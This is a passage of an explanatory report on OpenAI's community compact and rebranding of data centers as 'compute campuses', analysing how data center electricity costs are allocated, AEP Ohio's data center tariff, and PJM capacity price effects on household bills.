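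There is good evidence that the work came before the national compact. On August 10, OpenAI (2026) published a letter to the governor of Texas about its commitment to responsible AI infrastructure in the state. The same month, OpenAI promised annual reports on hiring, community investment, water and energy for the Ohio campus, and said it would develop an Ohio Community Compact with residents. The Georgia plan from July also included a community compact.

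On November 1, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported what OpenAI intended to do after the midterms. Tom's Hardware drew on that report the day before the election in *OpenAI considers rebranding data centers to 'AI compute campuses'*, which mentions both community agreements and infrastructure commitments. OpenAI could hardly have drafted a national compact and a policy blueprint in the two days after the vote.

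Still, OpenAI could see the opposition before the election. Protesters had rallied in July against the campus that Related Digital is developing for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline, Michigan, and Ohio towns were already passing moratoriums. Work that started in August could easily have been a response to the same discontent that voters expressed in November. The election probably explains the choice of date. It may also have changed the wording, but outsiders can't tell without seeing an earlier draft.

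The election results gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio after promising to pause new data center permits and tighten construction rules, Seetharaman reports. OpenAI has large campuses built or planned in all three states. It also had ties to the losing side through its president, Greg Brockman, who had personally given $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump. When reporters asked how OpenAI would win over skeptical Democrats, Lehane cited his years working for Bill Clinton and Al Gore.

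Lehane had taken a less conciliatory tone just before the vote, in a memo reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. He warned that a data center moratorium could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote" to go to war in Iraq. Several Democrats who supported that war later had to defend their votes in presidential campaigns, so he presumably meant that politicians who backed a moratorium would come to regret it. The memo is consistent with the compact, because OpenAI was offering communities conditions on construction while still opposing a halt.

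### Why "compute campus"?

The new name was also public before election day. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported it as "AI Compute Campuses". OpenAI had already used "AI campuses" in its January plan, so the main change is the word "compute".

OpenAI justifies the name on economic grounds. According to Sataua, the company says in its blueprint that specialized equipment and regular hardware upgrades can create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers, so a campus helps the surrounding area more than one would expect from its buildings. Lehane told reporters that the hardware would need updating every three to five years, and contrasted these projects with the older idea of a data center as "a black box in a pasture" that did little for the local economy.

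Allen Adamson, a brand strategist whom Sataua interviewed, doubts that the name will help. "You can’t rename your way out of a problem," Adamson said, comparing the change to Facebook renaming itself Meta while remaining a social media company. Adamson also thinks "campus" oversells the sites, because the word suggests a university, or at least a place where people research AI, while residents will get servers and power equipment.

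Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and is trying to persuade his party to support AI safeguards, expects the term to confuse people at first. He said that once they understood what was coming, they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs.

Adamson allows that a new name can work when it follows a real improvement in the product. OpenAI could reply that it published the compact along with the name. But the compact applies only to future campuses, so residents can't yet visit one that has operated under it and judge whether it is better to live near.

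## What does paying the "full cost" of electricity involve?

A campus can pay every charge on its electricity bill and still leave other customers with part of the cost of serving it. The bill usually includes only a share of the cost of equipment used by several customers, and it leaves out the effect of the campus's demand on the prices its neighbors pay. OpenAI's promise to pay "the full cost of the electricity we use" and of "the infrastructure needed to serve us" could therefore mean quite different sums, depending on which costs count and how the utility commission divides them.

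### The costs a campus causes

| Cost | What the campus's bill normally covers | How the cost can reach other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Every megawatt-hour the campus uses | Extra demand brings costlier plants into use, which raises the market price or the utility's average fuel cost |
| The campus's own substation and line | All of it, in advance or through a monthly charge | The campus leaves before it has finished paying |
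| Shared transmission upgrades | A share, usually based on the campus's draw at the peak | Other customers pay the rest |
| New power plants | A share, if the utility owns the plants; otherwise whatever the campus's supplier charges | The utility adds the plant to the rate base, and everyone's rates rise |
| Reserves | A share in proportion to the campus's demand | The region has to buy more spare capacity at a higher price |
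| Higher market prices | The increase on the campus's own purchases | Everyone else pays the increase on theirs |

There is little dispute over the cost of a campus's energy and its own substation, because the energy is metered and the substation is invoiced. The cost of reserve capacity is easy to overlook. If a grid operator wants 15% more capacity than its forecast peak demand, a campus that draws 1,000 megawatts at the peak requires 1,150 megawatts of power plants.

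The cost of shared transmission is harder to assign. In February 2026, PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for a region that includes Ohio and Virginia, selected a major transmission project for the Columbus area. The utility American Electric Power (AEP, 2026) said the project would support rising electricity demand and economic growth there. Data centers account for much of the new demand that AEP expects in central Ohio, but the project will also make supply more reliable for households and factories, so engineers cannot calculate exactly how much of the project is attributable to data centers.

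Weak oversight makes the question harder still, because nobody can establish which customers made a line necessary if no regulator checks whether it is needed. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, complained to federal regulators about local transmission three years ago. *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint* (Howland, 2026) reports the office's claim that Ohio utilities have since planned more than $4.3 billion of local transmission without adequate scrutiny. That figure covers local lines of all kinds, so it isn't an estimate of what data centers cost.

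### Average cost or incremental cost?

A commission usually allocates costs in three steps. It sorts the utility's spending by function, such as generation or transmission. It then classifies each cost by what drives it, which may be the highest demand the system has to meet, the total energy sold, or the number of customers. Finally, it divides the costs among groups of customers. If data centers account for 30% of demand at the peak, they pay 30% of the costs that the peak drives. The method works best when the peak hours are hard to predict. A data center that knows which few hours count can draw less power then and reduce its share of the costs, even if the utility built the lines to serve it at full power.

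Commissions can skip these steps for equipment that serves a single customer. Under direct assignment, the utility charges that customer the whole cost. This works well for a private substation, but for shared equipment the commission has to choose between average and incremental cost.

Suppose a utility's customers draw 9 gigawatts at the peak and its transmission system costs $900 million a year. A new data center campus adds 1 gigawatt and needs upgrades that cost another $200 million a year. If the utility charges everyone the average cost, it divides $1.1 billion by 10 gigawatts, so the campus pays $110 million. The other customers pay $990 million, which is $90 million more than before. If the utility charges the campus the incremental cost, the campus pays the full $200 million and the other customers' bills don't change.

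If the upgrades cost only $50 million a year, average cost becomes the higher charge. The campus pays $95 million at average cost, and other customers save $45 million. At incremental cost, the campus pays $50 million and other customers save nothing. A developer would prefer average cost in the first case and incremental cost in the second. Charging whichever is higher would protect other customers in both.

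Charging incremental cost also has a problem, because the charge depends on who connects first. One campus may use the last spare capacity on a line and pay almost nothing for upgrades, while the next may trigger a $500 million project, even though both contribute equally to the shortage. Commissions can deal with this by studying several requests together and dividing the cost among them, but the result is then partly an average.

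### An example: $1.2 billion of new lines

In an illustrative case, a utility spends $1.2 billion on lines for a campus and recovers $120 million a year for 20 years, including its return on the investment. Its 1.5 million other customers split equally whatever the campus doesn't pay.

| What the campus does | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–20 | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 40% throughout | $48 a year | $48 a year | $48 a year | $960 |
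| Pays everything throughout | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pays everything, then leaves after year five with no security | $0 | $80 a year | $80 a year | $1,200 |
| Pays everything, then leaves after year five with security for five years at 80% of the charge | $0 | $16 a year | $80 a year | $880 |

*Cost to each of the other customers*

Without security, a campus that pays its full share for five years and then leaves costs other customers more than one that stays for 20 years and pays only 40%. With security, the departing campus costs them almost as much as the one that pays 40%. The money runs out after year ten, when the lines still have half their payments to go. (A household would rather pay later than sooner, so these totals somewhat exaggerate the cost of an early departure.)

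Most of the debt also remains after five years. The payments work like those on a mortgage at about 7.75%, so the early ones are mostly interest. By then the campus has made a quarter of the payments, but the utility would still need about $1.04 billion to pay off the lines. Utilities normally recover more of an investment in the early years, which would reduce that sum to $900 million.

The example also assumes that nobody else wants the lines. In a fast-growing area, another data center might take over the connection within a year or two, and other customers would then lose little. A replacement customer would be harder to find for a remote site with lines built for several gigawatts. The utility's shareholders could also absorb part of the loss if the commission decided the utility had been careless in building for a doubtful customer.

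### How a campus can pay its whole bill and still raise everyone else's

Suppose that new demand lifts the price in a capacity auction by $150 per megawatt-day, which means that each megawatt of capacity, old or new, costs $150 more for every day of the year. For customers who use 140,000 megawatts, the increase is:

140,000 MW × $150 × 365 days = about $7.7 billion a year

A household that draws three kilowatts at the peak would pay about $164 more a year, or $14 a month. A one-gigawatt campus in the same region would pay about $55 million more for its own capacity. The campus would have paid its bill in full, but its payment would not reduce the $7.7 billion.

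A single campus would rarely cause an increase that large. To estimate one campus's share, an analyst would have to rerun the auction without its demand, and the result would depend on which other projects the analyst left in.

Most of the extra $7.7 billion goes to the owners of plants that were already running, whereas the money spent on a new power line pays for new equipment. The higher price is supposed to persuade investors to build more plants, and if they do, it should fall again. But plants take years to build, and customers pay the higher price in the meantime. A developer that wants to avoid raising capacity prices could arrange for new power plants or batteries to open at the same time as its campus.

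### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

Large-load tariffs mainly address the risk that a campus shrinks or leaves. One of the stricter examples is the data center tariff of AEP Ohio, the American Electric Power subsidiary that serves the Columbus area and much of the rest of the state. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved the tariff on July 9, 2025, by adopting a settlement between AEP Ohio and the commission's staff, the Consumers' Counsel and others (PUCO, 2025).

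The tariff applies to new data centers, and expansions of existing ones, of 25 megawatts or more. A developer must own or lease its site, or hold an option to buy it, and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study of how to connect it. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, developers that go ahead sign a letter of agreement and an electric service agreement. Under the letter of agreement, the developer reimburses all of the utility's construction costs if it cancels the project, or delays it by more than 12 months, before the power is due to come on. The electric service agreement governs payment once the campus is running.

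The central term of the service agreement is a minimum bill, which requires a large data center to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses much less. A campus that reserved 1,000 megawatts but drew only 400 would pay for 850. For smaller data centers, the minimum starts at 60% and rises with size, reaching 85% at about 117 megawatts. AEP Ohio's previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. If the average data center uses only about half of its connection's capacity, as Smith and colleagues estimate, the higher minimum will often determine the bill.

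The contract covers a build-up period of up to four years and the eight years after it. During the build-up, the developer must reserve at least 50% of its final capacity in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth. These minimums discourage developers from reserving far more power than they expect to use soon. AEP Ohio also counts neighboring facilities under common ownership as one, so a developer can't avoid the tariff by splitting a campus into buildings of 24 megawatts each.

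A data center can leave its AEP Ohio contract early by paying a fee of three years' minimum charges, but only after the fifth year following the build-up. With a four-year build-up, that means after year nine of a 12-year contract, so the fee equals the minimum charges the customer would have owed by staying. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes the fee as a penalty of three years' payments, which makes leaving early sound cheaper than it is. A customer can reduce its obligation by transferring up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, but AEP Ohio must find the transfer technically feasible, and neither company may profit from it.

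Collateral lets the utility collect on these obligations if the customer runs out of money. AEP Ohio requires a developer to provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of all the minimum charges over the contract. Cash is the safest form for the utility, while with a letter of credit, a bank pays if the customer doesn't. For a large campus with the slowest permitted build-up, half of the minimum charges equals about 5.4 years of the full minimum bill, so AEP Ohio's requirement is close to the last case in the table above, which has five years of security at 80% of the charge.

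The tariff exempts a customer from collateral if it has credit ratings of at least A- and A3 and holds more than ten times the required amount in cash. A financial sponsor can count toward this test if it also signs the contract. The exemption is reasonable for a company with very large reserves, though a credit rating can fall substantially during a 12-year contract. How far residents can rely on OpenAI's promises depends partly on whether the company could pass such a test.

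These terms still leave some costs with other customers. They set how much capacity a data center must pay for and for how long, but they don't by themselves make its rate equal to the incremental cost of serving it. If new lines cost more than the standard rates bring in, other customers pay the difference. The contract can also end long before the lines wear out. In the $1.2 billion example, if a campus paid the full cost for 12 years and then left, every other customer would still pay $640 over the remaining eight years of the recovery period. *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power lasts 25 years, which would be longer than the recovery period in this example.

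The tariff also covers only delivery, because AEP Ohio doesn't own the power plants that supply its customers. Ford (2026) reported in *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs* that in August 2026 the PUCO dealt with one part of the supply charge. AEP Ohio buys electricity at auction for customers who don't choose a supplier. If a large data center had joined this default service, suppliers might have had to buy a great deal of extra power at short notice, and they could have raised their offers to allow for that risk. Data centers must now give 180 days' notice, and AEP Ohio will buy their electricity separately and charge them the full cost, according to the PUCO. The order protects households from that risk but not from a rise in regional capacity prices, which households' suppliers still have to pay.

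### Did the tariff get rid of speculative projects?

Before the tariff, developers had asked AEP Ohio for more than 30,000 megawatts. Peak demand from all of the utility's customers has been between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts in recent years, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). After the tariff, developers paid for studies of 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites, and by February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, less than a fifth of the original requests.

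More than half of the requested capacity disappeared in the first drop, when developers had to pay the study fee of at most $100,000 and show that they controlled a site. That fee is trivial for a project that would cost billions, so many developers had probably filed requests in several places and intended to build in only one. The second drop is harder to interpret because it came when developers saw the contracts, and it may include serious projects that went elsewhere because of the terms.

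The Buckeye Institute, a free-market research group, considers that a serious drawback. Its *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff treats the utility's most promising customers as liabilities and that rates should welcome large customers who can adjust their demand. The group also objects that AEP stopped accepting new data center connections for 28 months before the tariff, without first getting the commission's approval. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel takes the opposite view. Its *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement and proposed an alternative that would have moved more of the costs onto households.

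The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has challenged the tariff in the state supreme court. It says the utility had no right to single out one industry and offered no solid evidence for the 30,000 megawatts. A tariff based only on load size would avoid the first objection. Utility Dive reports that regulators in Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia have approved large-load tariffs for other AEP utilities.

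The association's president, Ryan Ausberger, also denied that the smaller contract total had changed anything. "AEP has not reduced its actual load forecast," he said, adding that the company had never used the 30,000 megawatts for planning. AEP's figures support that second claim. In a September 2025 presentation published by PJM (2025), AEP reported a queue of 38 gigawatts in Ohio but put only 11.1 gigawatts of new data centers into its forecast. That was 85%, the tariff's minimum, of the 13.0 gigawatts in paid study requests. But AEP Ohio told the commission in February that PJM's transmission planning would now use the lower total of signed contracts. If so, the forecast for these projects has fallen by about half.

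Forecasts affect household bills because PJM uses them to decide how much capacity to buy. Customers can pay higher capacity prices now for data centers that never open. A tariff that removes doubtful projects from the forecast can therefore lower capacity costs across the market, even though its charges cover only the wires.

The 5,642 megawatts are just under a third of the 17,861 megawatts that AEP Ohio had under contract in February. It signed contracts for the other 12,219 megawatts on weaker terms, before the tariff took effect. Those data centers are exempt from the tariff for now, though a pending rate case could change that.

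The tariff also did not stop data centers from coming to Ohio. Company officials said AEP's contracts with large customers across all its states rose 22% to 84 gigawatts (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). Most of the increase came from a 10.4-gigawatt data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio, apparently the campus where OpenAI has leased 8 gigawatts. The site could draw about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers combined drew at their recent peak.

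### What OpenAI's wording covers

OpenAI's promise clearly covers the energy a campus uses, its delivery charges, and the substation and line that serve only that campus. It also covers the campus's share of capacity and reserves, since those appear on the bill. Deutscher thinks it also covers grid upgrades such as new overhead power lines. That is the natural reading when a line serves only the campus, but the compact doesn't say whether OpenAI would pay the average or the incremental cost of a line that others share. In the earlier example of $200 million a year in upgrades, OpenAI could pay either $110 million or $200 million and call either amount the full cost.

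Whether the commitment covers new power plants is uncertain for a similar reason. A plant built for one campus is arguably part of "the infrastructure needed to serve us", but if a utility builds a plant to meet general growth in demand, OpenAI might pay for it only through its ordinary rates.

"The electricity we use" could refer to metered energy alone, which matters when a campus reserves more power than it uses. The utility has to keep the whole connection ready, and a minimum bill like AEP Ohio's recovers most of that cost. OpenAI also promises financial assurance if a project is "reduced", but it would need to say what the reduction is measured against. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of their Abilene campus in Texas this March and kept to the 1.2 gigawatts already committed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. The expansion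 would have added 600 megawatts. Other customers need security for an expansion like that if a utility has started building for it, but not if it exists only in the developer's plans.

The compact makes no promise about higher market prices, but OpenAI has gone further in Georgia. *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* states that "electricity rates will not go up for residents because of this project". This promise is easier to make in Georgia than in Ohio because Georgia's main utility owns power plants and doesn't depend on a capacity auction. OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute used a looser standard in the August letter to the governor of Texas, writing that AI infrastructure should "pay its own way" (Ruddarraju, 2026).

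A local compact could settle most of this in a few sentences. It could commit OpenAI to pay the higher of average and incremental cost for shared equipment, and to keep its security in place until the utility has recovered what it spent on the campus. The state commission would still set the rates, but OpenAI could agree to a special contract or make an extra payment toward construction.

### What changes if the campus has its own power plant?

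A campus with its own generators and no grid connection would impose almost none of these costs on other electricity customers. It could still affect them indirectly, because a large gas plant competes for fuel and turbines with the plants that supply the grid.

Most campuses will also want a grid connection, for backup or for part of their supply. Suppose a campus uses 1,000 megawatts, generates 700 and buys 300 from the utility. If its generators fail, it needs another 700 megawatts immediately. Either the grid has to keep that capacity ready, in which case the campus should pay for it all year, or the campus has to shut down computers at once. AEP Ohio's tariff takes the second approach, requiring equipment that can instantly cut the campus's demand by at least as much as its generators were producing.

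On-site power also doesn't necessarily remove the need for big transmission lines. SoftBank's "Flagship" project in Ohio combines roughly 10 gigawatts of data centers with about 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants, but still includes new 765-kilovolt lines, which AEP Ohio will build (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). Under the state agreement approach, a state takes responsibility for the cost of transmission it wants. Ohio could then charge the developer for all of it or spread it among the state's customers.

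Electricity from on-site gas plants costs about $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, perhaps 50% to 100% more than grid power, according to Jesse Cohen of the clean energy group RMI in Heatmap News' *What Data Centers Hooking Up to the Grid Means for Clean Energy* (2026). Cohen says developers accept this because they can open sooner, and that they are "pretty insensitive to price". These figures imply a premium of roughly $33 to $83 per megawatt-hour. Paying all $120 million a year for the lines in the earlier example would add about $14 per megawatt-hour for a one-gigawatt campus running at full power, or $27 if it ran at half. A developer that can afford its own gas plant to open sooner could therefore afford the whole cost of those lines.

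## Have data centers raised other customers' bills?

From 2019 to 2024, average retail electricity prices generally rose less in states where electricity use grew faster, and in some of those states prices fell after adjusting for inflation. Researchers at the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found this pattern, which supports developers' claim that large new customers help everyone else. But in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, data centers have since added billions of dollars to the cost of power plant capacity, and households there are already paying some of it.

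### Why prices rose less where demand grew

*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), explains the pattern by pointing out that most spending on the wires went to replacing old equipment, which utilities would have had to do anyway. Extra sales spread that cost over more electricity, as in the earlier example where the charge fell from 10 cents to 8. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the review. Google is a major data center builder, although the review also presents the case against the industry at some length.

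The pattern is weaker evidence about household bills than it appears. Companies prefer to build where power is cheap and plentiful, so low prices may have attracted some of the growth. The average price can also fall without any household paying less. Suppose a state sells 10 TWh to households at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and 10 TWh to businesses at 9 cents, for an average of 12 cents. If a data center then buys 5 TWh at 7 cents, the average drops to 11 cents, but households still pay 15.

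Growth can also raise the average price when the new plants and lines needed to serve it are expensive, as in the earlier example where the charge rose to 12 cents. Rivera Rivota and colleagues write that utilities in nearly all of the country now have to build new plants and lines to serve new demand, and that the cost of building them has risen with equipment prices and the expiry of tax credits.

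LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends the price data through 2025. National electricity prices rose 2.6% after inflation between 2024 and 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026), and that increase accounts for most of the 3% rise since 2019. In Virginia and Texas, two of the largest data center markets, real prices had been falling and began to rise. A single year of data can't show that data centers were the reason, but the earlier pattern may not continue.

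### What data centers added to capacity costs in PJM

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, the country's largest grid operator. It covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Its capacity price rose 833% for the year that began in June 2025.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, compares the result of each auction with an estimate of what capacity would have cost without data centers. PJM's market participants fund its work through a fee. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centers caused $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction, or 38%. Over the last four auctions they caused $29.4 billion, or 46%. The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction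 Report* (2026). ("Base residual auction" is PJM's name for its main capacity auction.)

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Monitor's estimate of data centers' part | Data center demand in the peak forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Not estimated | Not given |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $16.6 billion for 2025 and 2026 together | 7,927 MW |
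| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | See 2025 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 21,470 MW |

Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for the year starting in June 2027 relates to data centers that developers had not yet built.

Data centers pay for capacity too, so other customers bear only part of the $6.3 billion from the latest auction. PJM's figures imply that data centers make up about 13% of the peak demand it forecasts for that year. If they pay 13% of the $16.4 billion, everyone else pays about $14.3 billion. Without data centers, everyone else would have paid $10.1 billion, so their increase is roughly $4.2 billion. It would be larger if some of the forecast data centers didn't come online. But PJM points out that utilities that own their plants or have long-term contracts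 are not exposed to the auction price.

The monitor's calculation also assumes that the supply of power plants would be the same without data centers. Without them, prices would have stayed low and some old plants might have closed, which would have pushed prices back up. The estimate therefore measures what data centers added in these particular auctions better than it measures what electricity would cost without them.

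Some analysts don't consider data centers the main cause. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the electricity market, so they have something to gain from finding fault with PJM's. Their estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the monitor's. When supply barely covers demand, a few gigawatts can move the price by hundreds of dollars. Removing the data centers would lower the price, and correcting the model might too, but the savings overlap, so they can't be added together.

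The high prices have so far brought in few new power plants. The latest auction secured 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, while PJM's forecast of data center demand had grown by about 4,400 megawatts since the previous auction. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes this to investors' uncertainty about how many data centers will open and how PJM will change the market's rules.

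### The price cap

Capacity would have cost far more without a price cap, which PJM adopted after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. In PJM's simulation of the latest auction without the cap, the price in most of the region was $554.72 instead of $325, and the total cost was $13.3 billion higher. The cap saved $3.2 billion in the first auction that used it, according to Utility Dive, and PJM's simulated price for the second implies a saving of around $9.6 billion. The estimated savings over the three auctions total about $26 billion.

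The cap is also why the monitor's estimate for data centers fell slightly between the last two auctions, even though their forecast demand rose by a quarter. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it.

PJM warns that a price cap can discourage investment, and the latest auction left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. The shortfall leaves PJM less room for error, though it doesn't mean there will be blackouts. In PJM's simulation of that auction, lifting the cap would have cost an extra $13.3 billion and secured only 77 more megawatts, because PJM had already accepted nearly everything on offer. The argument for higher prices is that investors might build more plants later.

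In February 2026, PJM's board decided to extend the cap to the following auction, which covers the year starting in June 2029 (S&P Global, 2026). PJM scheduled that auction for December 2026, but in November the monitor and state consumer advocates asked it to wait, warning that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*).

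The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, gave one reason for waiting in an August letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). PJM is introducing stricter checks on the data center projects in its forecast, which it usually completes in February. The office also argued that developers were finding it harder to get local approval. The November ballot results strengthen that argument, particularly for Ohio.

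### What has reached household bills?

Customers began paying the first of the higher capacity prices in June 2025. In the first half of 2026, wholesale electricity in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, about 50% more than a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics attributes $11.11 of the $114.50 to data centers' effect on the capacity price. That is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $10 a month for a home with average U.S. electricity use, if its supplier spreads the cost evenly over every kilowatt-hour.

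The actual amount varies. A home that runs its air conditioning heavily on the hottest afternoons may account for more than its share of capacity costs, and a utility that owns power plants may need to buy little capacity at auction.

Data centers' effect on capacity charges explains only part of the recent increase in wholesale costs. Of the $38 rise between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, about $23 came from energy and $13 from capacity. Energy averaged $155 per megawatt-hour in January, more than three times its cost in June. Data centers probably contributed to energy costs too, but Utility Dive reports that the monitor's estimate leaves out any effect on energy or transmission.

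Capacity charges have also risen for large businesses. A 10-megawatt industrial customer that paid around $6,000 a month in 2024 will probably pay about $70,000 a month in 2028, according to an energy company executive quoted by Utility Dive.

Unlike in PJM, data centers are not yet directly raising costs in most regions, according to Canary Media, a clean energy news site.

The PJM evidence matters most to OpenAI in Ohio, where the company has leased space at the 8-gigawatt campus. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that under PJM's current rules, technology companies cannot keep a promise to protect other customers from data center costs. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer sets the price for everyone else.

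### Special contracts and transmission charges

A utility can also shift costs through the prices it sets for individual customers, as Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). They found that many data centers buy electricity under confidential special contracts rather than published rates. Utilities often use these contracts to offer discounts, and if the price is below the cost of serving the data center, other customers make up the difference. Consumer advocates often can't see the terms, and state commissions may feel political pressure to approve the contracts.

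Martin and Peskoe also object to how utilities classify new equipment. A data center may pay for its own substation while the utility describes the larger lines behind it as a reliability upgrade that benefits everyone. Because utilities earn a return on what they build, they have little reason to build less. These are good reasons to suspect that households are paying some of the data centers' costs, but they don't establish how much. Secrecy prevents advocates from checking the contracts and researchers from adding up the discounts.

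Amazon commissioned a study from the consulting firm E3 that reached a more favorable conclusion. E3 compared what large data centers pay with the additional cost of serving them in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. According to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, E3 found that through 2030 the data centers would either leave other customers' rates unchanged or pay more than they cost to serve. A typical 100-megawatt data center paid about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve in 2025, and E3 expects that surplus to reach $6.1 million by 2030.

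That surplus is modest. Ten such data centers, with a combined demand of one gigawatt, would have contributed $34 million in 2025, or $17 each if shared among two million customers.

Rivera Rivota and colleagues also cite a bolder estimate for the California utility PG&E, in which each gigawatt of data centers lowers household bills by 1% to 2%. They write that PG&E's 10 gigawatts of proposed projects could therefore cut bills by more than 10%. The calculation relies on spare capacity in a grid that runs at only 45% of its capacity. The first few gigawatts might fit within that spare capacity, but the tenth could need new power plants and lines, and developers may not build all ten. According to the review, the savings also depend on regulators charging data centers up front for their grid upgrades.

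According to the review's summary of an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, utilities in seven PJM states, including Ohio and Virginia, charged customers $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission lines and other equipment to connect data centers. That is probably the cost of building the projects rather than one year's charges, because it would be more than a quarter of what all PJM customers pay for transmission in a year (they paid $7.4 billion in the first half of 2025). If customers repay it at 10% a year, as in the earlier example of new lines, the annual cost is about $430 million, which is still substantial, especially for equipment meant to serve particular companies.

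Another study in the review found that wholesale prices near data centers were up to 20% higher than in places more than 150 miles away. Congested lines are a likely reason. A household near a data center wouldn't necessarily pay 20% more, because utilities usually charge the same rates across their territory.

### Other reasons bills have risen

In many states, data centers have contributed less to rising bills than wildfires, storms or old equipment. The estimates below come from Rivera Rivota and colleagues' review, except the last, which comes from the monitor.

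| Cause | Where | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire prevention and damage | California | About 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 17% of what utilities collect |
| Credits for homes with rooftop solar | California | Up to 2.5 cents |
| Hurricanes in 2024 | Florida | 1.2 to 3.2 cents on residential prices |
| Winter storms in 2024 | Maine | About $20 a month for an average Central Maine Power household |
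| State requirements to buy solar power | Some states | 0.25 cents on average |
| Data centers' effect on capacity charges | PJM | 1.1 cents at wholesale |

The effects can't be added into a national total, because each applies to a different place and some are temporary. But they explain how residential prices could rise more in California than in any other state between 2019 and 2025, by 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, without data centers being the main reason.

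Replacing and strengthening the local grid adds to customers' bills almost everywhere. Seventy percent of the country's power transformers are at least 25 years old, and annual investment in distribution equipment grew by 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. Utilities recover that investment over decades, so customers have only begun to pay for it.

Natural gas causes more of the variation from year to year. It produces 43% of US electricity and often sets the wholesale price. In the early 2000s, fuel and purchased power accounted for about 95% of the increase in utilities' costs, though utilities were spending much less on their grids then. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes higher electricity prices from 2021 to 2025 partly to gas prices, which were volatile because of extreme weather and growing exports, and partly to a sharp rise in distribution spending.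 Rhodium expects growth in electricity demand to help keep grid spending high through 2030.

### How the studies fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from timing. LBNL's comparison of states ended in 2024, and PJM's customers didn't start paying the higher capacity prices until June 2025. For five years, a state could have benefited from spreading its fixed costs, then faced a higher market price in the sixth.

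In Virginia, E3 found that data centers cover the cost of serving them, while the monitor found that data center demand raised capacity prices across PJM, which includes Virginia. Both findings can be correct, because comparing a data center's payments with the cost of serving it leaves out the higher price that other customers pay for their own capacity. Findings can also differ because a data center on a published rate may pay more than it costs to serve, while one with a secret discount may pay less.

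The evidence is strong enough to reject the common claims that data centers caused most of the increase in American electricity bills since 2019 and that they have only helped other customers. In PJM, they have clearly made capacity more expensive, by an amount many households would notice.

The monitor has not estimated how much data centers added to PJM's energy and transmission charges, and the discounts in special contracts are mostly hidden. Utilities will add the cost of the plants they are now building for data centers to rates over the next several years, so data through 2025 can't show the full effect. None of these studies isolates the effect of a single OpenAI campus. To do that, an analyst would need to know how much power the campus drew at the hours of highest demand, what it paid the utility and which equipment the utility built to serve it. OpenAI has promised to publish each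 covered campus's electricity use, but not its power contracts.

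## Can a campus use less power when the grid is short?

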